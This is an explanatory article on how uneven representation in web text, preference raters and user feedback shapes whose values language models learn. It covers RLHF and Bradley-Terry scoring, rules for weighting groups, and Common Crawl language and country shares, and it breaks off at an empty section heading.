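# How uneven representation of people in training and feedback shapes whose values AI learns

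## How AI systems learn values from people

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers train these models in stages, and the training material at several stages reflects people's judgments about what is right, fair, polite or worth wanting. Some of this material is text that people wrote for other purposes, often years earlier. Some comes from workers paid to compare answers, and some from users of finished products. "Values" here means what people prefer and approve of, as far as their writing and choices show it.

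People contribute very unequal amounts of the writing used to train AI systems. A software engineer who has posted online daily for twenty years and a farmer who has never posted may use the same chatbot, but its developers had plenty of the engineer's writing to train on and none of the farmer's.

The best-known way of putting people's judgments into a model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect comparisons between answers, train a second model to predict them, and tune the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still calls RLHF the dominant paradigm for this. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as only one component of "post-training", the techniques that developers apply after the first and largest stage of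 training. Both start from the method that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used for OpenAI's InstructGPT, and that OpenAI reused with slight changes for ChatGPT.

### One question through the stages

Suppose a user writes that her mother can no longer live alone and asks whether to take her in. People disagree about this, both between countries and within families. One possible answer (the "duty answer") urges the user to make room for her mother out of duty. Another (the "choice answer") treats a good care home as an equally decent option and tells her to weigh her own work and health.

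Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text, most of it from the web. After this stage, the model continues a question as text instead of answering it. In Lambert's example, given "What is the capital of France?", it may produce another question about the capital of Germany. Given the question about the mother, it might produce the rest of a forum post or a reply to one. If most such replies on the web urge duty, the model's reply is more likely to do so too. The model therefore picks up writers' values from how often they appear in the text, and nobody asked the writers for their consent. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that many people whose web data is used in pretraining do not know this.

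In the next stage, developers show the model prompts together with good responses, and it learns to imitate them. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote responses to about 13,000 prompts, so a contractor who got the question about the mother would have set the pattern for the model's answer. Language models now often write the responses instead, and Lambert judges that this synthetic generation "has largely won" at this stage. For example, the Allen Institute for AI used about a million examples for its open model Tülu 3, most of them written by other language models. The new model also imitates any leaning those older models had on the care of parents.

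Then developers collect preference comparisons, which are judgments that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. The people who make these judgments for training are called raters, and they may be paid workers, volunteers or users. Much of the method's appeal is that comparing answers is easier than writing them. The chosen answer need not be good, only better than the other. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with each other on roughly 73% of comparisons. To save money, the team assigned most comparisons to only one contractor each. On a question like the one about the mother, then, one person's view would usually have been used to represent everyone's.

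### From comparisons to a score

The comparisons go into a reward model, a model that learns from them to give any answer a numerical score. In the rest of training this score stands in for people's values. The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If answer 1 has score r1 and answer 2 has score r2, then

P(a rater prefers answer 1) = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

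Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1 and gives 0.5 when the scores are equal.

If the duty answer scores 1.2 and the choice answer scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8. σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the reward model predicts that raters will pick the duty answer 69 times in 100. Only the difference matters, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same prediction.

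Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the rater picked. The penalty is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if the rater picks the duty answer, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if she picks the choice answer. The less likely pick also moves the scores about 2.2 times as much. Over many comparisons of the same two answers, if the model is free to fit them, these adjustments balance when the predicted probability that the duty answer wins equals the share of comparisons it won.

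A good deal disappears in that step. A difference of 0.8 could come from raters who all lean slightly towards duty and waver from day to day. It could equally come from a population in which 69% are sure that the daughter owes her mother a home and 31% are sure that she does not. The Bradley-Terry model treats both as noise around one underlying strength. Nor does the score record who made which comparison, and so pooling everyone's comparisons already divides influence among the raters. (The scores do not come from raters alone, either: a reward model usually starts life as a pretrained language model and keeps some of the leanings of its text.)

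### Tuning the model against the score

In the last step of InstructGPT's training, the language model writes answers to 31,000 new prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, and the developers choose the penalty's strength, β.

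Lambert derives what this procedure would arrive at if it worked perfectly. For two answers, the result comes down to

new odds = old odds × e^((r1 − r2)/β).

Suppose the model starts by giving the duty answer and the choice answer equally often. With β = 1, the duty answer rises to 69%, the same as the share of raters who preferred it. With β = 0.1, it rises to 99.97%, so users would almost never see the choice answer, even though 31% of raters preferred it. The starting point also matters. If pretraining and the example answers had left the duty answer at 20%, tuning with β = 1 would raise it only to 36%, although most raters preferred it. Real training stops short of this ideal, so these figures show the direction of the effect but are not estimates of its size.

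Direct preference optimization trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as the reference.

Newer training methods add many more rounds and use much of their computing power for reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code. Developers still depend on human judgment, or a model's imitation of it, for questions that a program can't check, such as whether a daughter ought to take in her mother.

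### Feedback from models and from users

Language models now commonly make preference comparisons in place of people, a method called AI feedback. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this early and on a large scale with Constitutional AI. People write a list of principles, and a model uses one of them to pick the better of two answers. A principle about honouring family obligations would favour an answer that stresses duty, while one about personal autonomy would favour an answer that stresses individual choice. At this stage the few people who write the principles have a great deal of influence, and so, less directly, does everyone whose text and ratings shaped the judging model.

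AI feedback is attractive because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a leading model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. The claim about AI data seems right, since any bias in the judging model recurs across the whole dataset. The claim about human data holds only if the raters resemble the people the model is meant to serve, which is in doubt. Lambert says it is unknown how much the makers of the newest models rely on each kind of feedback.

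Finally, AI systems can learn from how people use them. Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some occasionally ask users to pick the better of two answers. Some companies train later models on these signals, while others use them only for evaluation. Products may also keep a memory of a particular user, so someone who complained last month about her mother's demands could get the choice answer today. Below, "interaction history" means both what a system has learned from training on past conversations and ratings and what it has stored about one person.

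Users also shape the training material, though less visibly, by deciding which questions come up. Most of the InstructGPT prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models. Ouyang and colleagues capped prompts at 200 per user, but for most of the project people got access through a waitlist whose first members were OpenAI employees.

Users' behaviour is also a poor guide to what they want, because it depends on their circumstances as well as their preferences, and circumstances differ between groups. A chapter in an online textbook, Stanford's *Whose?*, calls this the inversion problem. For example, a user who never presses thumbs-down may be content, or she may find it awkward to press while typing with one hand on a bus.

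### Representation, familiarity and influence

Inferring that a model favours the people who supplied most of its data conflates three quantities that can vary independently.

Representation is a group's share of the text, raters or comparisons that a system learns from. That share depends on which unit is counted. On the InstructGPT project, a contractor who ranked nine answers to a prompt produced 36 pairs, six times as many as the 6 pairs from a contractor who ranked four. But Ouyang and colleagues averaged the penalty over all the pairs from a prompt, so the two rankings had about the same weight in training.

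Familiarity is how accurately a system predicts what a person or group prefers. Ouyang and colleagues measured it, though not under that name, by splitting their contractors into five groups, training reward models on four and testing them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters from the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out raters 69.6% of the time, a small gap. But the left-out raters belonged to the same small team, so the test doesn't measure how well the models would have predicted the choices of people quite unlike the contractors.

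A group's influence is how much the system's choices change when the group's preferences do. Measuring it requires reversing those preferences, retraining the system and checking how its answers change.

A group can be mentioned often in pretraining text while writing almost none of it. One example would be a small religious community that stays off the internet but that journalists and anthropologists have written about for a century. A model trained on that text may correctly predict that most members would choose the duty answer, or it may have learned an outsider's caricature, and only the members could tell which. But no member rates answers or uses the product, so if the whole community changed its mind about care homes tomorrow, no score would change until an outsider noticed and wrote about it.

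OpenAI's researchers did not supply most of the comparisons for InstructGPT, but they still influenced its values by writing the raters' instructions and settling doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues therefore count themselves among the people whose preferences they aligned the model to. Ziems and colleagues observe that most end users, by contrast, have little control over the design of the systems they use, however much those systems affect their lives.

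### Two groups and a question

To keep the calculations simple, suppose a population is split into two equal groups, A and B. The system learns from observations, which may be comparisons, ratings or passages of text, and nine in ten of them come from A. With 1,000 observations, 900 come from A and 100 from B. If the population is 200 people, each member of A supplies nine observations and each member of B supplies one. Suppose also that most of A prefers the choice answer and most of B prefers the duty answer.

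This example fixes representation at 90 to 10, but not how accurately the system predicts each group's preferences or how much influence each group has. Nine times as much evidence will normally make A easier to predict, though not if A's members disagree among themselves and B's all think alike. Influence depends on how the developers use the data. They could estimate each group's preference separately and weight the two estimates equally, which would give A and B equal influence even if the system predicted A's preferences much more accurately. Or they could pool all 1,000 observations and fit one score.

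An AI system that knows some people better than others may give their values more weight. When feedback is pooled, people who supply more of it may have more influence on the result. The system may also be less accurate about people it knows less well, because it has to guess their wishes and may fall back on a default that suits the people it knows better. Differences in how much people use the system could add to either effect. Stanford divides learning from preferences into elicitation, learning, aggregation and decision, and describes how a small imbalance might grow across these stages. In its invented example, an assistant helps scientists review each other's papers. Senior reviewers have more time and write longer reviews, so the developers collect more data from them and the assistant learns their style best. Senior reviewers then find it useful and use it more, which produces more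 data about them, while junior reviewers get poor help and gradually stop using it. The example shows that such a loop is possible, but not how often one occurs in deployed systems or how strong it is.

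## Deciding whose values should count

In the example of groups A and B, A is half the population and supplies 90% of the observations. That is far more than its share of the population, but if nine in ten of the product's users belong to A, it matches A's share of users exactly. An auditor who believes that the two groups should count equally, whatever their size, would call 90% too much in either case. Whether a group is over-represented therefore depends on the choice of a reference population, the people whose values the model should reflect, and a weighting rule, which divides influence among them.

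The word "representative" is similarly incomplete. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace more than a century of dispute over the word and conclude that it "can rarely stand alone". *Predictive Representativity* (2025), a paper on skin-cancer detection, separates three senses. A sample may be representative because everyone in the population had a known chance of selection, because it contains enough people from every subgroup, or because it suits the question at hand. These senses can conflict. A random draw of forty raters from a whole country gives everyone a known chance of selection, but about two times in three it would include no one from a community that makes up 1% of the country.

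The choice of population can also hide who was left out. In 1929 Helen and Robert Lynd published *Middletown*, a study of Muncie, Indiana, which they had picked partly for being as typical as possible of American life. They left the city's growing Black population out of their results. One of their tables, which Chasalow and Levy reproduce, shows the share of schoolchildren who agreed that the white race was the best on earth, but omits Black pupils' answers. Many readers still took the book to describe the whole country.

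### Five possible populations

A product's users are the obvious people to count, since they ask the questions and act on the answers, but the product influences who its users are. Once the junior reviewers in Stanford's peer-review example had given up on the assistant, an auditor who compared it only with its remaining users would find a better match than before. Counting only users also leaves out people who never use a system but are affected by it, such as researchers whose papers are under review and the mother in the question about the care home.

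The citizens of one country are relatively easy to define and count, and they have a democratic claim over systems that affect public life. But most chatbots are used in more than one country, so a developer would need either a separate standard for each country or a reason why one country's citizens should set the values for the rest. The people a model affects arguably have the best moral claim, but nobody has a list of them from which to draw a sample.

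Relying on experts makes sense when a question has a factual answer. From 1862 an American farming magazine, and soon afterwards the Department of Agriculture, estimated the nation's harvest by asking one farmer of good judgment in each district about the crops around him. These reporters were useful because they had better judgment than their neighbours. In the 1920s, errors led the department to ask farmers only about their own farms, and it then mattered whether the reporters were typical. A geriatrician can say what tends to happen to people who move into care homes, but she has no special knowledge of what a daughter owes her mother.

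The remaining option is to let the developer decide. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives two arguments for this. A company has a reputational interest, and perhaps a free-speech interest, in how its model talks to people. And if the company decides, everyone knows whom to blame for the result. Coyne also sees a risk of elitism and paternalism, because a few unelected designers would be choosing for everyone else.

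### What raters are there to do

Even after developers settle on a population, they can ask raters to do different jobs, and Coyne distinguishes three. Raters may extend the designers' judgment by answering as the designers would if they had time. They may supply evidence about a fact or what some population thinks. Or they may have authority, so that their verdict gives the developer a reason to act because of who they are, as a legislature's vote does. Each job requires recruiting different people and combining their answers differently.

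| Job | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | People who tend to agree with the designers | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own | Majority; disagreement is noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | See whether raters agree | Usually majority |
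| Evidence about a population | A representative sample, or good judges of its opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | Agreement is no test | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to say this? | Agreement is no test | Needs an argument about fairness |

The raters' role determines how to interpret the earlier result that 69% of them preferred the duty answer. If they extend the designers' judgment, the other 31% probably made mistakes. If they are evidence about a population, the split itself is the finding, and a developer who treats the majority view as a consensus discards it. If they have authority, a 69% majority may be enough to decide the question.

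Coyne reads OpenAI's InstructGPT project as an example of extension. The team screened applicants by how often they agreed with the researchers, with a soft cut-off of 75%. An Anthropic project, also from 2022, fits the evidence role better because it let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Neither case shows what these companies ask of raters today.

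A developer that selects raters for agreeing with its staff can't legitimately present their verdicts as the public's, and Coyne warns that a company might do so to avoid responsibility for harm. But raters can both provide evidence and have authority, as a jury does. People accept a jury's verdict both because it tends to be right and because its members were chosen at random.

The right role for raters depends on the question. Coyne assigns a model's tone to the designers, drug dosages to raters who know about them, and offensiveness to a sample of the community. He gives raters authority over whether a model should take sides in a political controversy. Reasonable people continue to disagree about the question about the mother, and no independent standard settles it. For such questions, Coyne allows either extension or authority. Authority has demanding conditions. The raters must be a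 random or representative selection of "the general population", and the developer must agree to be bound by their decisions. Coyne does not say which country's population he means, so the first condition leaves open the choice of reference population.

Majority rule is the usual starting point when raters have authority. People accept it more easily when they win some votes and lose others. A minority whose values differ on many questions may lose nearly every vote, and then the choice of weighting rule matters a great deal.

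### Rules for dividing the weight

Suppose group A is 80% of the reference population, group B is 20%, and a model needs one policy for questions about ageing parents. Policy X always gives the choice answer, which A prefers, and policy Z always gives the duty answer, which B prefers. Policy Y presents both answers. The first two columns show each member's gain, on a scale that means the same for everyone.

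| Policy | Gain to A | Gain to B | Equal weight per person | Equal weight per group | Lowest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0 |

Giving each person equal weight favors X, while giving each group equal weight or giving priority to the worst served favors Y. The makeup of the population matters as much as the rule. If group A were only 60% of the people affected, X would score 1.8 and Y would score 2.0 with equal weight per person, so Y would be chosen under that rule too. The same is true whenever A's share is below two-thirds.

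**Equal weight per person.** The best-known argument for adding up everyone's gains is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each person's preferences obey expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability and summed. It assumes that the system's preferences do too. And it assumes that whenever everyone prefers one option, the system prefers it as well. The system's utility must then be a weighted sum,

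U = w1·U1 + w2·U2 + … + wn·Un,

with weights that stay the same whatever the outcome.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show where the adding comes from. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. Under one arrangement a coin toss gives both of them their favourite or both of them a coconut. Under another, one gets a favourite and the other a coconut, and the coin decides which. Each person has a 50% chance either way, so neither minds which arrangement applies, and the two must be equally good overall. There can be no bonus or penalty for Ann and Bob doing well together, and what remains is a sum. (Anyone who thinks that equality matters in itself will object at this point.)

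Harsanyi's theorem does not settle the weights, because a person's utility numbers have no natural unit. Anyone can double Ann's numbers and halve her weight without changing a single choice. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about a later version of the theorem, which cannot guarantee equal weights unless the scale has a meaning. According to *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), several famous rules for adding utilities differ only in their implicit choice of unit. Harsanyi got equal weights from a further argument, that a fair judge should choose as if she had an equal chance of being anyone. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk instead use the principle of impartiality that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Both arguments require comparing levels of well-being between people. Kenneth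 Arrow, whose work founded modern social choice theory, thought such comparisons meaningless, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

This is a practical problem for developers. A preference comparison shows at most which answer a rater prefers, not how much more or less the difference matters to her than to other raters. Developers would need another source for the gains of 3, 2 and 0 in the table.

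The theorem has two more weak points. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that it fails when people assign different probabilities to the same outcomes. That is likely here, since A and B may disagree about how residents of care homes fare. The economist Amartya Sen also objected that the utilities in the sum need not be amounts of well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, two people with 5 units each have more total utility (4.47) than one with 10 and one with none (3.16), though total well-being is the same. Applying the same square root to the gains in the table puts Y narrowly ahead of X, by 1.41 to 1.39, with every person still weighted equally. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer that if someone already ranks riskless options by the sum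 of individual utilities, Harsanyi's conditions do lead to a weighted version of that sum. Their reply helps people who already accept the sum, but it doesn't settle the weights.

Some people favor **equal weight per group** because they think a minority should have some influence even where its numbers would give it almost none. Coyne mentions this view and adds that weighting by group can make sense when raters supply evidence or have authority, but not when they only extend the designers' judgment. One drawback is that each member of B counts four times as much as each member of A. The result also depends on who draws the group boundaries. If A is split into four groups of 20% each, X wins again.

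**Giving priority to the worst served** protects people who would otherwise lose every time. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests that, where people disagree sharply about harm, a developer might even put all the weight on whoever objects most. In that extreme form, the rule ignores everyone else, so a policy that gave A 100 and B 1.9 would lose to Y.

It can also go against everybody's wishes. Suppose Y gave each group only 1. Tossing a coin between X and Z would give each group an average of 1.5, so everyone would prefer the toss. A rule that looks at the worst-served group in each outcome would still pick Y, because the toss always leaves one group with nothing. A forum post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, raises this objection to every rule other than a weighted sum (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to align AI with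 what humanity would want on reflection). The objection applies only to an AI that obeys expected utility theory. A rule that compares the groups' averages would choose the toss, but it would break one of the theory's axioms.

One rule is to **weight people by their stake** in the outcome. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives two reasons for choosing raters whom a possible harm would affect most directly: they have more to lose, and they usually know more about the harm. It also considers giving some people a veto, such as copyright holders when most users would enjoy a model that reproduces protected stories. In the example, the rule selects Y if each member of B has more than twice the stake of each member of A, and Z if each has more than eight times the stake. But if the gains in the table already reflect what each person stands to gain or lose, multiplying by stake counts it twice.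 The rule is better suited to plain ratings, where a mild dislike and a ruined life can get the same score.

### Values that may deserve no weight

All of these rules can give weight to contempt for other people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that if most raters fail to notice antisemitic tropes or demeaning images, weighting all ratings equally will produce a model that harms the people targeted. It proposes treating ratings as evidence about what matters, rather than as what matters in itself. A developer can then discount a rating that misses a harm, just as it would discount a wrong answer about a drug dose.

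Whoever decides which values to discard gains influence over everyone else. Early Gallup polls seem to have undersampled Black Americans, immigrants, women and poorer people partly because they did not fit the pollsters' idea of a likely voter. It is safer to rule out preferences by their content than to rule out people. A rater who wants the model to insult a minority would lose her say on that question but keep it on care homes. Some cases would still be hard, because some people see the duty answer itself as a demand that daughters give up their careers.

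### Favouring the person who asks

A doctor or lawyer properly gives the wishes of a patient or client more weight than a stranger's, and perhaps an assistant should do the same for its user. Gârbacea (2026) makes a similar argument in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a single model trained on the average will suit the 60%, while a model that adapts to each user can suit everyone. Critics reply that nobody could hold developers to a common standard if every user had a different model. Gârbacea responds that tone and level of detail may vary, but standards for factual accuracy, safety and harm to third parties must be the same for all users.

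Those limits leave much of the question about the mother open. Gârbacea would allow adaptation with safeguards on a value-laden topic like this one, but the answer also affects a third party. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a good assistant as one that works from the user's values and doesn't pretend to know which option is best in a hard choice, but also takes other people's values into account. Such an assistant could help the daughter decide according to her own values and still raise what the move would mean for her mother.

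A yardstick can therefore give users extra influence over their own conversations without partiality, provided the allowance is the same for everyone. If the assistant readily follows a user from A who wants the care home, but argues with a user from B who wants her mother at home, it is favouring A, and a general permission to favour users doesn't justify that.

### What to write down before measuring

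A model that always follows policy X passes an audit based on equal weight per person and fails one based on equal weight per group. An auditor who chooses the rule after seeing the results can therefore pass or fail the model at will. Before measuring anything, she should record:

- the reference population, with a place and a date, and how it differs from the people who supplied the data, since even a perfect sample of one population is no guarantee of how a model will perform for another;
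- the groups she will compare and who drew their boundaries, which, as *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) points out, depend on what the system is for;
- the unit she will count, such as people, comparisons or passages of text;
- the job of the raters for each kind of question;
- the weighting rule, written as a formula, and the source of any numbers for gains or stakes;
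- the preferences she will ignore, and on whose decision;
- how much extra influence users may have over their own conversations;
- the gap that will count as a failure.

For questions about ageing parents, she might choose the adults of one country in 2026 as the population and group them by their answer to a survey question on family duty. She might treat raters as having authority, give each person equal weight, and ignore any preference for demeaning old people. Users could choose the tone of an answer but not whether it mentions the parent's interests. She would count it as a failure if a group's share of the weight differed from its share of the population by more than five percentage points.

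## Finding out whose text the model was trained on

Developers get much of their web text for pretraining from Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes free copies of billions of web pages. Before training, they usually select languages, delete duplicates, drop pages that a filter scores as poor, and add other material such as books and code. An auditor should therefore count both the raw pages and the text that remains after filtering.

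Few web pages record who wrote them in a form that a program can read. An auditor whose reference population is the adults of one country must therefore estimate their share of the text from indirect signs, mainly the language of a page, the ending of its web address, and what authors write about themselves.

### Shares by language

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) compares how much of Common Crawl is in each language with how many people speak it.

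| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Pages ÷ speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.28 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.39 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.17 |

English has about 13 times as many pages per speaker as Arabic. The 18.5% figure for English speakers is far above the share of people who grow up speaking the language, so it must include second-language speakers. Language is therefore a poor guide to nationality. An English blog post by a woman in Lagos about caring for her mother goes into the same total as one from Ohio.

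The English share also depends on how it is counted. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* counts sites instead of pages and puts English at 49.5% in August 2026. *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that English makes up about 20% of all web pages and Chinese 19%. Multilingual sites may explain part of the gap, because a count that gives each site one language misses the others. OBDILCI estimates that 15% of sites are multilingual, with five languages each on average, which works out at 1.6 language versions per site across all sites.

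The auditor should use the figure for the crawl, because a model cannot learn from pages that nobody collected. But the estimate for the whole web helps her see what a developer could do about a shortage. If OBDILCI is right, Common Crawl misses plenty of the Chinese writing online. Common Crawl acknowledged in 2024 that its data had "always been biased towards English content".

African languages have much less text in the usual sources. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), 53 of them together account for less than 5% of Wikipedia's articles, while German alone accounts for 4.6%. In FineWeb2, a collection of more than four billion web documents in languages other than English, Russian makes up 13.3% and all the African languages together less than 0.5%. Among the African languages, Afrikaans has more text than Swahili in both sources, although Swahili has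 far more speakers.

For small languages, even these counts are rough, because a program must first identify the language of each text. Common Crawl (2026) describes a test in which people labelled more than 373,000 lines of web text in 109 language varieties. The best of eight programs scored only 60 out of 100 on F1, a measure that falls when a program misses lines in a language or wrongly assigns other lines to that language. A developer who relies on such a program may discard text in a small language before any quality filter runs.

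### Shares by country

Common Crawl also publishes the share of pages by web address ending. In its 2026 crawls, 29.70% of pages have European endings, 8.89% Asian, 2.97% South American and 0.61% African. Another 44.95% end in .com or .net, which belong to no country.

The gaps between individual countries are even wider. A 2025 Common Crawl release included 103 million pages from Germany's .de domain, or roughly 12 for every ten Germans. It included 18 million from India's domain, about one for every 80 Indians, and 1.6 million from Nigeria's, about one for every 150 Nigerians.

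Those ratios are exaggerated because many people publish on sites that don't use their country's ending. The United States' ending, .us, had 5 million pages, while the Czech Republic's had 28 million, because Americans mostly publish on .com. Many Indians and Nigerians do too. Anguilla, a Caribbean island with fewer than 20,000 people, had more pages than Nigeria because technology companies all over the world use its ending, .ai. Country endings are useful for comparing places where most sites use the national one, such as Germany and Poland, but they can't be used to measure how much text Americans wrote.

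The ranking of countries also depends on whether pages or domains are counted. Russia's web domain ending (.ru) had more pages than Germany's (.de), but only about half as many registered domains. Counting pages gives more weight to countries with very large sites.

The make-up of the crawl also changes from year to year. Pages with European domain endings fell from 22.76% of the crawl in 2012 to 5.97% in 2013, and were back at 21.49% by 2017. The European web did not shrink by three-quarters in a year, so the drop must have come from how the crawler chose pages. An auditor therefore needs to know which years' crawls a developer used.

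### Pages that no person wrote

Language models wrote some of the newer text on the web. The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026) reports that the Pew Research Center examined a random sample of 10,000 pages in July 2026 and found strong signs of AI authorship in about a tenth of them. The share was about 10% on .com addresses but only about 1% on .edu and .gov. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, it was more than a third.

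Text that a model wrote or edited is more common in English than in other languages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates the share of pages in Common Crawl that contain such text. In August 2026 the share was 12.7 percentage points lower for bilingual pages than for English-only pages, or 0.61 times as high, which implies that about a third of English-only pages contained it. The estimate is well above Pew's, probably in part because it includes text that a person wrote and a model edited. The detector is less reliable outside English, so the true gap between languages could be larger or smaller.

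An English page about care homes may have been written by an older AI model and reflect that model's leanings rather than any person's view. Developers also use AI models to generate training text, which a count of web pages would miss. Wilson and colleagues note that Microsoft trained Phi-4 on about 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), around 40% of them generated by other AI models.

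### What quality filters remove

Developers often train a small program to tell reference text, such as Wikipedia and books, from ordinary web pages. The program scores every page by how much it resembles the reference text, and developers discard the pages with low scores.

Filtering can change representation a good deal without anyone intending it. Suppose group A wrote 900 of 1,000 pages and group B wrote 100. A filter that keeps half of A's pages and a quarter of B's leaves 450 and 25, and A's share rises from 90% to 94.7%. In general,

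odds of A to B after filtering = odds before × (share of A's pages kept / share of B's pages kept).

Here the odds double from 9:1 to 18:1. If the developer then trains on some sources several times, the number of repetitions also multiplies the odds.

Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, applied the kind of filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3 to articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate an article as high quality if it came from a larger school in a wealthier, better-educated and more urban area. The ratings did not correspond to factual accuracy or literary acclaim. Lucy and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected 10.3 million descriptions that website owners had written of themselves and applied ten filters to the sites. They found that some quality filters in effect selected by topic, and some language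 filters missed English from certain parts of the world.

Developers have changed their filters since then, but newer ones still respond to style. Common Crawl's report describes a 2026 test of the filter behind FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of educational web text. Reformatting documents as Wikipedia articles changed the filter's decision on about 7% of them. Another team found that neural network filters tend to rank AI benchmark questions among the best documents. A filter may therefore keep an encyclopedic article on elder care but discard a daughter's account of a bad year with her mother.

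An auditor who knows whose pages a filter removes still has to check whether the pages it keeps express different values. For the question about the mother, the auditor could draw 500 pages on caring for parents from those the filter kept and 500 from those it removed. Readers who don't know which sample a page came from would then mark whether it leans towards duty or choice. With samples this large, a difference of more than about six percentage points is unlikely to be chance. If the samples match, the filter has changed who is represented without shifting the balance of opinion on this question.

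### What outsiders cannot learn about closed models

All these counts require the training text, or at least a description of how it was put together. Outsiders usually have neither for a closed model. They can see which pages Common Crawl offered, but not which crawls the developer used, how it filtered them, which books and private archives it licensed, or how much of the text other models wrote. Meta and Google let anyone download their Llama and Gemma models, but they have not published the pretraining text either.

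LLMSurgeon, another project in Common Crawl's report, uses only a model's outputs to estimate the mix of text types it was trained on. Such a method might reveal that a model learned from a lot of forum text, but not whether the people on those forums lived in Lagos or Ohio, or what they thought about care homes.

### Values that survive into reward models

An auditor without access to the training text can still test what a model has kept from pretraining. The reward model is a good place to look because it is usually built from an existing language model, called the base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the base model's values remains in the reward model.

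They built on a method that five of them had used in a 2025 study. The researchers gave a reward model a question and recorded its score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a one-word answer. When the question was "What is the greatest thing ever?", a reward model built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest and one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. Across ten reward models, the choice of base model explained 27% of the variance in how far their rankings differed.

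In the 2026 study, researchers gave 54 prompts to each of ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. Half the prompts were versions of the question about the greatest thing, and half asked for the worst. The researchers then looked up where each model ranked words from a list compiled by psychologists. The list includes words of agency, such as "success" and "skills", which concern individual goals, and words of communion, such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships with others.

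When prompted for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed when the models were prompted for the worst thing, as expected if the rankings reflect values and not just a general tendency to rank certain words highly. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), conventionally a small to medium effect. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33, compared with five and zero for the Gemma-based models.

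A second word list, for moral concepts, gave less consistent results. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. This difference clearly reversed on the negative prompts only for care. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher whether the prompt was about the best thing or the worst, which looks more like a general tendency to score those words highly than a moral stance.

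An auditor would have to score full answers to the question about the mother to find out whether a Gemma-based reward model would rate the duty answer higher and a Llama-based one the choice answer. The word lists don't support that prediction. "Families" is a communion word and "choice" an agency word, which fits it, but "duty" is on the list of authority words, which Llama-based models ranked higher.

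### Where the difference begins and how long it lasts

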